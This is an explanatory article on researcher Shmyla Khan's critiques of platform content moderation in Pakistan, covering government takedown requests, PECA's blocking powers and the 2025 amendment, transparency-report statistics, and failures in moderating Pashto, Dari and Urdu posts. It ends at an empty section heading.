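# Shmyla Khan on content moderation, government takedowns and app bans in Pakistan and the Global South

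## Who Shmyla Khan is, and who controls online speech in Pakistan

Shmyla Khan is a Pakistani lawyer and researcher who writes about technology, gender and freedom of expression. She did most of the work discussed here at the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a non-profit that the lawyer Nighat Dad founded to work on online harassment, data protection and free speech. Much of Khan's writing is about content moderation, which covers the rules, people and software that platforms such as Facebook and TikTok use to remove, restrict, label or demote users' posts. Foreign companies write most of the rules that apply in Pakistan, but the government can demand that they remove a post, and it can block an entire app.

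Khan took up three disputes that show how this works in practice. The first is over the Pakistani government's requests that Facebook and other companies take posts down, and the companies' reports disclosing those requests. The second is over moderation in Pashto and Dari, which the companies' systems handle poorly. The third is over TikTok, which the country's telecommunications regulator blocked four times in 2020 and 2021, twice by its own decision and twice on the order of a provincial high court.

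### Khan, DRF and the companies

Khan has a first law degree from LUMS, a university in Lahore, and a master's from the University of Michigan, according to a speaker profile from the event organiser SiberX. She has lectured on law, technology and gender. An early profile by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes her as a project manager at DRF working on gender, privacy and online expression. She used the same title in late 2019. Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani site that covers internet governance, lists her as DRF's research and policy director.

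She held that post when she wrote *Short-termism of the Donald Trump ban*, about the platforms' expulsion of Trump in January 2021. Khan argued that no analysis of moderation is complete without considering the economic interests behind the platforms. She wanted antitrust law used to break up the largest companies, and she wanted users in the Global South (loosely, the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America outside the richest markets) to act together against firms thousands of miles away.

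Khan has continued to write about platforms, including a March 2025 piece on Pakistan's block on X, formerly Twitter. Her author page at The News, a Pakistani daily, lists columns on internet shutdowns, misinformation law and AI regulation. The latest, *Ctrl + Press* (May 2026), is mostly about AI and journalism. It covers moderation briefly, mentioning independent journalists' complaints about ever stricter platform rules and shadow-banning, in which a platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people. Her byline there is "researcher and campaigner on human and digital rights issues", with no DRF title.

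DRF has worked with the companies it criticises. In November 2019 Facebook organised a talk on women's safety online, at which Khan described the threats women face, including blackmail and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Dawn's *Facebook to launch digital literacy programmes in Pakistan next year* (2019) named DRF as a local partner in the programmes, which Facebook planned for 2020. The partnership evidently did not silence Khan, who criticised Facebook's moderation in a column published seventeen days after the talk.

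Dad's connection to the company is closer. In May 2020 Facebook named her one of the first twenty members of its Oversight Board, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan's Nighat Dad named as member of Facebook's oversight board* (2020). The Board makes binding decisions on individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, according to Asia Society's *Nighat Dad Joins Facebook Oversight Board* (2020). An undated profile from the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations body, also lists her as a member. Readers of DRF's research on Meta, Facebook's parent company, should know about these connections, though they don't show that DRF goes easy on Meta.

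DRF and the companies share some complaints about Pakistani legislation. DRF's website carried a notice titled *Asia Internet Coalition trade body expresses concern over PECA Amendments*. The coalition, whose members include Facebook and Google, objected to the 2025 changes to Pakistan's cybercrime law, and DRF has criticised the same law for years.

### Two layers of moderation

Khan's November 2019 column, *Moderating 'content' in democracies*, describes two layers of moderation on Facebook. The first is the company's community standards, its worldwide rules on matters such as hate speech, violence and child abuse, which software and human reviewers apply. The second is national law. A government may ask Facebook to restrict a post that breaks no company rule but that the government considers illegal. If Facebook agrees, it blocks the post only in that country, which is called a local-law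 restriction.

Suppose a man in Peshawar posts a video accusing a named army officer of seizing his family's land. Facebook's software checks the video against material the company has already banned and estimates how likely it is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the software can remove the video automatically. In a doubtful case, or after complaints from other users, a human reviewer may decide. If either removes the video under the community standards, neither the man's neighbours in Peshawar nor his cousin in London can see it. Facebook may also leave it up but show it to fewer people. Khan counts such ranking decisions as moderation too, since they determine what gets attention.

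Accusing an officer of theft does not in itself break Facebook's rules, so the video may stay up. The officer then complains to the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the regulator that licenses phone and internet companies. The PTA sends Facebook a takedown request, a government's demand that a platform remove or restrict specified content. Facebook may refuse. It may block the video only in Pakistan, so the neighbours can no longer watch it but the cousin still can. Or its staff may review the video again, decide that it did break the community standards, and remove it everywhere. That removal would look from outside like ordinary enforcement of company rules, even though a government complaint prompted it.

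Khan objects to both the community standards and the local-law restrictions. She argues that ordinary users have very little say over the standards, and that it made little sense for Facebook to call more than two billion members a single "community". Her example is Facebook's real-name policy, which was hardest on transgender users, whose official papers often do not match their identity. She also thinks companies defer too readily to governments when they restrict content under local law. Pakistan accounted for 31 per cent of Facebook's local-law restrictions worldwide in the first half of 2019, and the "anti-state" material that Facebook restricts could include protest and dissent.

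These objections are in tension. A company that is not accountable to the public needs some outside check, but in Pakistan that check has been a regulator that asks for more removals. Khan grants that regulating speech is hard. She ends the column by calling for free speech law to catch up with automated decisions and corporate power, but she does not say what such a law would contain or who would enforce it. This omission matters because she also objected to the law Pakistan already had.

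### Section 37 and the power to block

That law is the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 (PECA). Most of it concerns crimes, which investigators pursue and courts try. Section 37 instead gave the PTA direct power over content. The PTA could remove or block information, or direct others to do so, if it considered this necessary in the interest of:

- the glory of Islam;
- the integrity, security or defence of Pakistan;
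- public order, decency or morality;
- or in relation to contempt of court, or to committing or inciting an offence under PECA.

Most of the list comes from Article 19 of the Constitution, which guarantees freedom of speech and, as The News' *Pressing the Press* quotes it, allows only "reasonable restrictions imposed by law". Section 37 lets the PTA make the initial decision about whether a restriction is necessary. The PTA could decide that the Peshawar video endangered public order without asking a court first. The man who posted it could then ask the PTA to review its own order and, if that failed, appeal to a high court.

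Khan's later writing focuses on this discretion. In *Compliance through bans* (2025), she noted that a year into the block on X, the authorities had given no reason beyond vague references to national security. She blamed both the breadth of their powers and the courts, which in her view had failed to put any limits on those powers.

Blocking one post differs both technically and legally from blocking a whole app. Facebook encrypts the connection between its servers and a user's phone, so an internet provider in Pakistan can generally see that a customer is using Facebook but not which post is on the screen. The provider therefore cannot single out the Peshawar video and block it. Only Facebook can do that, and it may refuse. Blocking a whole app is much easier because the PTA can order the providers it licenses to stop carrying traffic to the app's servers, without the company's consent.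 Everyone in the country then loses the app, except people who use a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country.

Section 37 refers to blocking access to "an information", which describes a video better than an app holding millions of them, but the PTA used it against TikTok. A regulator that can cut a company off from a whole market has considerable leverage when it asks for the removal of one post, even if it never mentions a ban.

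### The 2025 amendment

Parliament rewrote much of this scheme in January 2025. The *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025*, published in the Gazette of Pakistan, creates a new regulator, the Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority (SMPRA). The Act doesn't change the text of Section 37, which gives its powers to "the Authority", but that term now means the SMPRA instead of the PTA. Under Section 50A, a transitional clause, the PTA continues its work until the SMPRA is established.

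The SMPRA has a chairperson and eight other members. The interior secretary and the heads of the broadcasting regulator and the PTA are members by virtue of their office, though the PTA's head may send another PTA member instead. The federal government appoints the rest and may remove them for inefficiency or misconduct. It may also issue binding directives on policy, and it makes the final decision on what counts as policy.

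The new body may order platforms to remove content on much broader grounds than the old list allowed. These grounds include material that is against "the ideology of Pakistan" or is "fake or false", and "aspersions" against any person. The Act specifically mentions judges, soldiers and legislators, and defines an aspersion as false and harmful information that damages a reputation.

The officer in Peshawar would find this law much more useful. If he says the video is false, he can apply to the SMPRA, which must issue whatever order it thinks necessary within 24 hours. In urgent cases the chairperson alone can have content blocked, and the other members have 48 hours to ratify the decision. Neither provision requires anyone to hear the man who made the video. Under one new restraint, the SMPRA must record its reasons when it directs other authorities to block something, and the block lasts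 thirty days, extendable once by up to thirty more. The Act sets no such time limit on orders sent directly to a platform.

If Facebook refuses, the SMPRA may take the company to a new tribunal and may also block the platform, partly or fully, until the company complies. The Act explicitly grants this blocking power, which the PTA had to read into Section 37.

The law also changes appeals. The government appoints the tribunal's three members: a chairman qualified to be a high court judge, a journalist and a software engineer. Anyone who loses there may appeal to the Supreme Court. Before the bill became law, Dad objected in The News' *Peca amendments make bad law worse, say digital rights activists* that this bypassed the high courts. The enacted text does bypass them for cases that go through the tribunal. It may also be open to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Mehram Ali v.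 Federation of Pakistan* (1998) that tribunals must be under the control and supervision of the high courts.

The man himself now runs a greater risk. A new offence, Section 26A, carries up to three years in prison, a fine of up to two million rupees, or both, for intentionally spreading information that a person knows or has reason to believe is false and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. Human Rights Watch (2025) called for the repeal or reform of the Act, partly because it never defines "fake or false". The Act does lack a definition, and this matters more for removals than for prosecutions, because a prosecutor must at least prove something about the accused's state of mind. To remove a post, the SMPRA need only find "sufficient reasons to believe" that it "may" be false "beyond a reasonable doubt". This wording combines a low standard of proof with a high one and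 leaves officials to choose between them.

Ministers defend the law as protection for people whom platforms ignore. At a seminar in Islamabad in November 2026, covered by Raza (2026) in *Pakistan plans registration for social media platforms and major content creators*, the law minister argued that a fabricated allegation can do damage that no correction repairs. The information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said the gap between company rules and Pakistani law matters most when someone reports harassment or a threat. Khan described similar failures of protection in 2019, but she also criticised how the authorities handled women's complaints. Pakistan's official human rights commission, the NCHR (2026), accepts that PECA exists to protect citizens from hate speech and harassment, but finds that the law's amendments and implementation have raised human rights concerns. DRF was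 more critical in *DRF Submission to OHCHR* (2026), which placed PECA among the measures that increasingly affect the safety of human rights defenders.

The SMPRA has been slow to take shape. The government named its first chairman, Ayaz Shaukat, and five members only in March 2026, according to Dawn's *Ayaz Shaukat to head social media regulatory body* (2026). In July the authority still had no budget, office or staff, and the tribunal did not exist, as Jehangir Nasir (2026) reported in *Pakistan's New Social Media Regulator Still Has No Budget or Office*. Nasir also mentions fines of up to 500 million rupees and a removal deadline of 24 to 48 hours for platforms, but neither figure is in the Act, which leaves fines to later regulation. At the end of October the interior ministry appointed a different chairman, Syed Azfar Ali Nasir, a lawyer and former provincial minister, for five years,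 according to Mahmood (2026) in *Azfar Ali Nasir appointed chairman of Pakistan's social media regulatory authority*.

This delay makes it unclear when the PTA's interim authority under PECA ends. Section 50A lets the PTA carry on until the SMPRA's "establishment", but the Act does not specify whether that means the appointment of the SMPRA's members or the day it can do its job. If it means the appointments, the PTA's authority ended in March 2026, months before the SMPRA had an office.

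At the November seminar, the interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, announced that platforms, streaming services and major content creators would have to register, and that each platform would have to name a representative in Pakistan. He gave no timetable and did not define "major". Journalism Pakistan's *Social media registration plan raises journalism concerns* warned of the effect on independent reporters who publish online. The 2025 Act lets the SMPRA require platforms to enlist but has no equivalent provision for their users, so registering creators would probably need new legal authority. Khawaja told the same audience that the authorities should try public awareness, dialogue and corrective action before considering a ban.

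## Government takedown requests and what transparency reports leave out

Regulators usually send takedown requests to companies in private. The public learns about these requests, if at all, from the transparency reports in which companies periodically publish figures on removals and government requests. Khan's November 2019 column was a response to Facebook's report for the first half of that year.

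### Facebook's figures for 2019

In those six months Facebook imposed 17,807 local-law restrictions worldwide, about half the 35,972 of the previous six months. Khan warned against reading the fall as a decline in censorship. In late 2018 Facebook had restricted 16,600 items to comply with a single order from the Delhi High Court, which inflated the earlier total.

The figures mostly support her account. Without the Delhi order, the earlier total would have been 19,372 and the fall only 8 per cent. But in Pakistan, the number of items Facebook restricted rose from 4,174 in the previous half-year to 5,690, the most in any country, according to Dawn (2019). Excluding both Pakistan and the Delhi order, restrictions fell by about a fifth.

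Pakistan's lead lasted six months. In the second half of 2019, Facebook restricted about 2,300 items there and 2,900 in Russia, which moved ahead, according to Dawn's *Pakistan among countries with most content removal requests*. The PTA may have asked for less, Facebook may have refused more, or one large batch may have inflated the earlier figure, as in India. The totals fit all three explanations, so a country's rank in a single report means little.

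Khan presented these figures alongside her two complaints, that users have little say over the companies' rules and that the companies give way to states. She conceded that newspapers and private television channels have always chosen what to publish, but said they never did so on this scale or largely by software. She added that the companies prefer to be seen as neutral "pipes", which spares them a publisher's legal responsibility.

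To remedy the companies' deference to states, Khan wanted closer scrutiny of their compliance with government requests. She also wanted the companies to tell the people affected, following the example of Twitter, which often told users when a government had complained about their tweets.

The figure of 5,690 counts the restrictions Facebook made, not the requests it received, so it doesn't establish that Facebook was deferential. Facebook would have granted nearly every request if the PTA had asked for 6,000 restrictions, but refused most of them if it had asked for 60,000. Restrictions and requests are easy to confuse. Dawn described Pakistan's share as a share of "requests", and the line above Khan's column described Pakistan as "seeking" 31 per cent of the restrictions.

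### What a count of restrictions misses

The PTA keeps its own tally, which gives some idea of how much it asks for. Profit, a Pakistani business magazine, published these running totals:

| Platform | Links the PTA processed | Links blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171,744 | 147,569 | 86% |
| TikTok | 128,626 | 125,600 | 98% |
| X | 92,945 | 53,872 | 58% |
| YouTube | 61,719 | 53,162 | 86% |
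| Instagram | 26,000 | 22,357 | 86% |

The totals are higher than those the PTA gave the Sindh High Court in April 2024, so they are probably later. They support Khan's charge of deference better than her own figure did, at least for every platform except X. But they are the regulator's own counts, and a link may have gone dead because the user deleted the post or the platform removed it for its own reasons. According to Dawn, the PTA told the court that it has to keep rechecking its links and that about 71,700 of the 1.34 million in its database were still accessible.

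The PTA's Facebook total is also hard to reconcile with Facebook's own figures. At the rate of early 2019, Facebook would have needed about thirteen years to restrict 147,569 items, and the PTA had held its Section 37 powers for only about eight. Facebook may have restricted far more in later years, but part of the gap probably comes from content the company removed for breaking its own policies. Meta's *Content Restrictions*, the current version of the report, excludes those removals.

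In August 2026, according to Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies*, the Saudi regulator asked Meta to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles, including some that carried political satire or belonged to news media and activists. Meta removed 92 of them under its community standards and blocked the other 91 in Saudi Arabia. Although Meta acted on all 183, only the 91 it blocked count as local-law restrictions. The video of the officer in Peshawar could be left out of the statistics in the same way.

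Governments also ask for things other than removal. That same month, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told Meta to adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based app, to limit the spread of posts about a traffic incident. The posts broke none of Meta's rules. Meta left them up but took the subject off the app's list of trending topics in Vietnam, and said it did so to keep Threads available there. Meta was deferring to the government under threat of a block, and no count of restricted posts would include what it did.

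Meta sometimes refuses these requests. When the same ministry demanded restrictions on 100 pages and profiles, many critical of the government, Meta temporarily restricted 23 and did not restrict the other 77. An "item" in such cases may be a page with years of posts, so one restriction can block far more speech than another.

The stated grounds for a restriction don't reliably show whether the post was dissent. Facebook's report for late 2019 listed blasphemy, defamation, campaigning against the polio vaccine and "anti-judiciary content" together. Digital Rights Monitor noted that an earlier report included "condemnation of the country's independence". The same total would include both a false claim that a vaccine sterilises children and a fair criticism of a judge.

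A regulator can also choose a misleading label. In the first half of 2018 the PTA asked Google to remove an open letter in which university teachers protested against the cancellation of events and the dismissal of professors. It cited PECA's section on hate speech, according to the American free-speech group FIRE. Google refused. We know what the letter contained only because Google described the request in its report, whereas a table of figures would have shown it only as alleged hate speech.

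### What Google's figures add

Google discloses more than Meta about what governments ask for. Google's *Government requests to remove content* gives the number of requests received and of items listed in them. It includes requests to check whether something breaks Google's own policies, even if Google then removes the item under those policies.

In the first half of 2021, Pakistan ranked fifth in the world by number of government takedown requests and fourth by number of items, according to Google's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021*.

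*Let's Face It* (Athar, 2022), an article that also quotes Khan, describes one batch of requests that shows the detail this kind of disclosure can provide. The PTA asked Google to remove 1,737 YouTube addresses for alleged hate speech or sectarian content, in 121 requests. Google restricted 1,132 of them in Pakistan and left 289 up. It asked for more information about 227, found that 86 were already gone, and could not act on three because they were malformed. Athar dates the figures to June to December 2021, but presumably means July to December, because Google's reporting periods end on 30 June and 31 December.

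Google restricted 65 per cent of everything the PTA listed, or 80 per cent of the videos on which it made a decision. Either figure is a defensible measure of compliance, and a campaigner and a company lawyer would probably choose differently. The number of requests doesn't help measure compliance, since each one listed about fourteen addresses on average.

The figures also don't show what kind of content Google removed. Google described the videos as mostly religious arguments between scholars and derogatory remarks about members of other sects. The arguments are ordinary religious debate, but the remarks may be incitement in a country where sectarian hatred gets people killed. Google did not say how many of the 1,132 videos were of each kind.

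Google categorises takedown requests itself, and its categories can differ from the grounds the PTA gave. Athar reports that Pakistan made 376 requests in the period, 13 per cent of them (about 49) for hate speech. Yet the PTA had sent 121 requests alleging hate speech or sectarian content. Google must have filed most of these under another category, probably "religious offence", which made up a third of the total. The hate-speech percentage is therefore a poor measure of how often the PTA complained of hate speech.

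Google's newest report, for January to June 2026, breaks down by outcome the items a country asked it to remove. India made 4,006 requests covering 65,091 items, according to IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026). Google removed 19,883 items under local law and 1,415 under its own policies. It took no action on 19,402 and found the information insufficient for another 17,473. Meta's count of restrictions would have included only the 19,883 items removed under local law.

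### Khan's demands for disclosure

In a DRF report on moderation in Pashto and Dari, Khan (2022) called the companies' existing disclosures inadequate and asked for "radical transparency", which meant much more than notifying users.

Khan's first demand was for open information about how far companies cooperate with governments, beyond takedown statistics. Three dealings between Google and Pakistan reported in 2026 show why, because a tally of takedown requests covers none of them. In August, a Pakistani minister, Talal Chaudhry, pressed Google to respect the country's "specific circumstances" and called proactive monitoring of social media essential, according to The Express Tribune's *Talal urges Google to remain sensitive to Pakistan's 'specific circumstances'* (2026). The next day, the newspaper's *PTA, Google sign agreement to make digital platforms safer for children* (2026) reported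 a child-safety agreement between Google and the PTA. The agreement involves training parents to keep children safe online, which is far from censorship. In September, *Watchdog presses Google over Pakistan data deal* (2026) reported that a watchdog was questioning Google about a data deal with Pakistan.

Proactive monitoring is especially hard to track this way, because if a company's software removes a video before anyone complains, there is no request to count. TikTok removed more than 22.5 million videos in Pakistan in the first quarter of 2026 under its own guidelines, about 12 per cent of its worldwide total, according to APP's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*. These are not government takedowns, and most may have been clear violations of those guidelines, but the figure cannot show whether official pressure influenced what TikTok's software looks for.

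The law sets limits on this demand. Google shares many removal requests with Lumen, a public research database of such notices, but withholds confidential court orders. Confidentiality is a good reason for withholding a particular order, but a much weaker one for not disclosing a company's regular meetings with a regulator or the terms of an agreement that both sides have announced.

Khan also wanted data on everything users and governments report, with the company's reasons for acting or not acting. She worries about abuse that stays up as well as speech that comes down. But publishing this data could compromise users' privacy. A woman who reports an intimate picture of herself does not want its address in a public database, and her harasser might recognise her from a detailed account of the complaint. Redaction could partly address this, and Google already removes private details before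 it sends a request to Lumen. Companies could publish only totals for complaints by individuals, and name the agency when the complaint comes from the state.

The third demand was that a company tell each user why it acted against a post and whether a person or a machine decided. This is the easiest to defend because it exposes nobody else and the company already has the information. TikTok publishes it in aggregate, reporting that automated systems made about 97 per cent of its removals worldwide in early 2026.

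Notice to users has improved since Khan first asked for it. Meta now tells users, in most cases, which state authority's request led to a restriction. It lists seven places where it does not, including India and Brazil but not Pakistan. Meta promises this notice only for content restricted because of a legal request, not for content it finds in breach of its community standards after a complaint, as with the 92 Saudi items.

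Notifying channel owners of a blocking order is most useful when they can act on it. In June 2025 a magistrate in Islamabad ordered the blocking of 27 YouTube channels, including those of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, his party and several journalists. YouTube warned the owners by email, according to VOI's *YouTube Threatens To Close Dozens Of Canals Of Criticism Of Pakistan Government*. The order did not cite any provision of PECA, as JURIST (2025) pointed out, and PECA gave the blocking power to the PTA, not to magistrates. Owners can raise these problems in court only if they know about the order, rather than just noticing that their viewers have disappeared.

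Khan's last demand, that companies publish their algorithms in full, is the weakest. A spammer who knew the score at which Facebook's software removes a post could keep editing the post until it scored just below that. Prateek Waghre of India's Internet Freedom Foundation told Athar, though not about this proposal, that social media is "an adversarial space" and that determined people find ways around its safety mechanisms. Publication might also achieve less than Khan hoped, since people can learn little from a trained classifier's code without the data and the tests.

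Her own report includes a better idea, that companies should share information for human rights audits. Auditors could test whether the software makes more mistakes in Pashto than in English without showing spammers how to evade it. But the public would have to trust the auditors, and Khan might not think audits are enough, since she saw publication as a way to correct the imbalance between platforms and users.

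### The social media rules of 2020–21

The PTA was hardly more open about these exchanges, and new rules could have made it even less open. In 2020 Imran Khan's government issued the Removal and Blocking of Unlawful Online Content Rules, which set out how the PTA should use its powers under Section 37. In December petitioners asked the Islamabad High Court to declare Section 37(1) unconstitutionally vague and to hold that parts of the rules went beyond PECA, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *IHC petitioned to declare Section 37(1) of PECA 2016 unconstitutional* (2020). Two months later the court told the government to consult more widely on the rules, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *IHC directs Government to consult more stakeholders for Social Media Rules* (2021).

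The government maintained that it had consulted 30 stakeholders in 19 meetings, according to Digital Rights Monitor, and said it had also consulted Facebook, Google and Twitter. The companies' trade body, the Asia Internet Coalition, complained in its letter *Industry comments on the Amendment* (2021) that the June 2021 draft repeated the previous one with minor changes.

Some of the industry's objections were about cost and convenience. It did not want to open offices in Pakistan, register there, or meet fixed deadlines of 48 hours, or 12 hours in an emergency. Google did not name Pakistan, but it had a more serious worry that under laws of this type, governments can pressure or prosecute local employees who have no say over what the company removes.

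The coalition's objection to secrecy bears on Khan's argument. The draft let state bodies, including intelligence agencies, complain about content through the PTA, which could keep the complainant's identity and the content confidential. The permitted reasons for doing so included preventing harassment of the complainant and further spread of the material. These are good reasons to protect the woman with the intimate picture but poor ones to protect an intelligence agency. A user who does not know what the complaint was or who made it will struggle to answer it. No transparency report could fill that gap, because the company itself might not know who had complained.

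The final rules came out in October 2021. According to *Pakistan tightens restrictions on social media giants* (Abbas, 2022), they kept the 48-hour deadline and required large platforms to register with the PTA within three months, open an office in Islamabad and give investigators decrypted data. The PTA could slow down or block a platform that disobeyed, or fine it up to 500 million rupees. The coalition had objected to the same maximum fine in the draft because PECA gave the PTA no power to impose fines.

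Abbas, a lawyer in Islamabad, took the government's reasons seriously, citing terrorism, militants' use of WhatsApp, and the companies' duty to deal with misinformation and hate. But he thought the grounds for removal were too vague to guide anyone, and noted that the rules required compliance with data protection laws Pakistan had not yet passed.

In November 2021 the high court appointed outside experts to advise it on whether the rules were constitutional. Nighat Dad was one of them, according to Dawn's *IHC appoints aides in social media rules case* (2021). The court also wanted a comparison with international practice. DRF prepared a brief dated January 2022, and Khan's 2022 report cites the brief's recommendations to the court on models of content moderation.

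Her report also explains how DRF could oppose the rules without taking the industry's side. She wrote that companies present a "false binary" between their own flawed standards and repressive state laws, and use it to avoid spending more on countries like Pakistan. On this view, a platform can understand local languages and politics without enforcing whatever the local government wants. This partly resolves the tension in her 2019 column, though it leaves open who would make companies develop that understanding.

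The court never settled the constitutional question in that case. At a hearing in February 2022, Chief Justice Athar Minallah said that other rights depend on free expression, but that free expression does not justify incitement (Ashraf, 2022, *Lack of freedom of expression will compromise other rights*). By May the government had changed, and one petitioner's party had joined the new coalition. Minallah referred the rules to the speaker of the National Assembly for review and amendment, and called the matter a test for the new government (Dawn, 2022).

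The rules remained in force. Digital Rights Monitor's *Timeline Pakistan* (2022) mentions reports later in 2022 that Google had registered a company in Pakistan under them. In a case that Meta referred to it in March 2024, the Oversight Board still described Pakistan's social media rules as requiring the removal of "blasphemous" content.

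## Moderation in Pashto, Dari and Urdu

Facebook makes most of its removals under its own community standards, with no government involved. To apply these standards well, its software and reviewers must interpret posts correctly. In her second criticism of the companies, Khan argues that they often fail to do this in Pashto and Dari. Pashto is the main language of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a Pakistani province on the Afghan border, and millions of Afghans speak it. Dari is Afghanistan's variety of Persian.

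### The DRF study

Khan's December 2022 DRF report on the two languages draws on research by Shafeeq Gigyani and Muhammad Tufail. The researchers followed 29 Facebook pages for three months, eight from traditional media and 21 from influencers and newer outlets. They also searched for 35 keywords to find viral posts. From hundreds of posts, they shortlisted those they judged false, hateful or otherwise harmful: 14 from traditional media, 25 from the other pages, 10 viral posts and 7 tweets.

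One of them was about a killing in Charsadda, in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. According to Khan, a disabled man believed to be an Afghan had killed a boy in a fight over pigeons. The boy's family set fire to the house where the man was hiding with his mother. He died, and she went to hospital. A page called Meena TV then posted in Pashto that "Gulkhanano", which Khan translates as "patriotic Pakistanis", had burnt a young man and his mother alive. The video with the post was unrelated to the fire.

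A reviewer relying on machine translation would see a news report of a horrible crime, and software that looks for insults would find very little in it. To spot the problem, the reviewer would have to know that the mother had survived, that the fire was revenge for a killing, and that the word "Gulkhanano" made a local feud look like an attack by Pakistanis on an Afghan.

Some of the researchers' other judgements are less secure. They classed a Meena TV post about Pakistani army centres in Afghanistan's Helmand province as misinformation because no electronic or digital outlet had reported it. A lack of coverage is weak evidence that a story is false, especially just after the Taliban had taken over Afghanistan. DRF also checked its early findings with seven local experts in Peshawar, but three of them worked for provincial government bodies, which have an interest in what counts as misinformation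 about the Pakistani state.

By May 2022, 26 of the Facebook posts had gone:

| Source | Shortlisted | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral posts | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Traditional media | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Other pages | 25 | 8 | 32% |

Khan suggested that software or users are more likely to flag viral posts. She also inferred that harmful posts on unverified pages are more likely to stay up, and that automated systems are bad at finding such material in Pashto and Dari.

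The figures cannot show that, because the researchers had no comparison group in English or Urdu, and Facebook may have left up just as many similar posts in those languages. They also did not know why any post had disappeared. Software, a reviewer or the page's owner may have removed it. If software removed the nine viral posts, it worked rather well. Not every post left up was a mistake, since Facebook often labels false stories or shows them to fewer people instead of removing them. Khan acknowledges that the study did not capture all these measures.

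The sample is also small and hand-picked. Even if it had been random, a gap as wide as the one between traditional media and other pages would appear by chance about one time in eleven.

Khan writes that viral posts classified as hate speech or misinformation were the most likely to be removed, but her table lists 8 of the 10 viral posts under "other harmful content" and none under hate speech. Across all the tables, only three items are labelled hate speech. Yet Khan describes most of the Dari material as sectarian hate speech, so either the shortlist contains very little Dari or the labels do not match her description. All five of her case studies are in Pashto. The table for other pages adds up to 26 posts, while the text gives 25 in one place and 26 in another.

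Her conclusion about Pashto was still probably right, and the better evidence for it comes from Facebook. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to American regulators and Congress. According to some of the documents, the company had no classifiers to estimate whether posts in Urdu or Pashto broke its rules. Facebook replied that it now had a hate speech classifier for Urdu but not for Pashto, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral in October 2021.

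Other documents described how little Afghan users could do about this themselves. Facebook had not translated its pages on hate speech and misinformation into Dari or Pashto and had no bank of local slurs to build filters from, according to Dawn's *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* (2021). According to an internal note from January 2021, cited in a CNN article published by the American television station KVIA, only a few of the categories for reporting hate speech were in Pashto, and the translation of "hate speech" seemed to be wrong.

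Facebook's "action rate" for hate speech in Afghanistan was 0.23 per cent, according to an internal study reported by Kissane in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*. Another memo gave an estimate of 3 to 5 per cent for the share of hate speech that Facebook deleted overall. The two estimates may rest on different methods, but the gap is large enough to support Khan's argument. Even by the overall estimate, Facebook missed nearly all hate speech, so its moderation worked badly in general and especially badly for speakers of Pashto and Dari.

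### The Taliban rules

Khan also accused Facebook of removing too much. She wrote that after the Taliban took power in August 2021, the company relied on its Dangerous Individuals and Organizations policy, which bans praise and support of listed groups, including the Taliban. It ended up removing posts and pages that countered Taliban disinformation, while rumours and hate speech spread.

Both failures can easily happen at once. Software can find the word "Taliban" in any language, whether the writer admires the group, mocks it or reports its announcements. The Charsadda post named no banned group and contained no obvious insult. Since stricter software would remove even more news reports and more lenient software would leave up even more abuse, Facebook can reduce both errors only by understanding the posts better.

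The best-documented mistake involved an Urdu post, and the reviewers knew the language. In January 2022 a newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had promised to reopen schools and colleges for girls and women. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes what followed. A user clicked "report post" but never finished the complaint. The click still triggered a classifier, which sent the post for human review. An Urdu-speaking reviewer removed it as praise of a terrorist organisation, and Facebook restricted the account of the page's administrator. A second Urdu-speaking reviewer rejected the appeal.

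The post then joined a queue for possible mistakes, to which Meta had assigned fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers, and it never reached the front. Meta restored it only after the Board selected the case.

Under Meta's internal guidance, reviewers had to treat as praise anything that "makes people think more positively about" a listed group. News that the Taliban will reopen schools fits that definition, even if the promise is empty, as this one was. The Board said it understood why both reviewers had made the mistake. More Urdu speakers on the error queue might have caught it, but they would probably have repeated it if they had applied the same definition. The Board, on which Nighat Dad sits, overturned the removal in September 2022 and asked Meta to narrow the definition and expand the error queue in all languages.

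Khan cites this decision to support her argument, but she conflates it with another case. She describes a Dari post by a self-described journalist, then the September 2022 ruling, and then says the original post was in Urdu. The Dari post came from an earlier appeal, which the Oversight Board described in *Announcing the Board's Next Cases and Changes to our Bylaws*. Its author, in Kabul, had written that the Taliban considered their goal "sacred and virtuous" and now had to rescue a broken economy. Facebook removed the post and again admitted an error after the Board chose the case.

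The Board never ruled on that removal. Someone deleted the post, and the case closed in December 2021, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Discussing the Taliban*. Khan can therefore cite two admitted mistakes instead of one, but no ruling on moderation in Dari.

She also compared Afghanistan with Ukraine. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Meta temporarily allowed phrases such as "death to the Russian invaders". Khan saw no guidelines for the Pakistan-Afghanistan region, where posts with the hashtag #SanctionPakistan ranged from criticism of the state to incitement.

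This is partly wrong, because the Board's decision lists several exceptions that journalists had found in internal documents. For 12 days in August 2021, "government figures" could call the Taliban the official government of Afghanistan without penalty. Until 3 September, users could repeat the Taliban's public statements without showing that they were reporting or condemning them. But these exceptions did not cover anger at Pakistan, and Meta had not told users about them, so a journalist in Peshawar could hardly have relied on them.

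Meta responded to the Board by reviewing its definition of praise and testing improvements to the error queue. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* lists nine languages in those tests, including Urdu but not Pashto or Dari.

### Arrogance, racism or revenue

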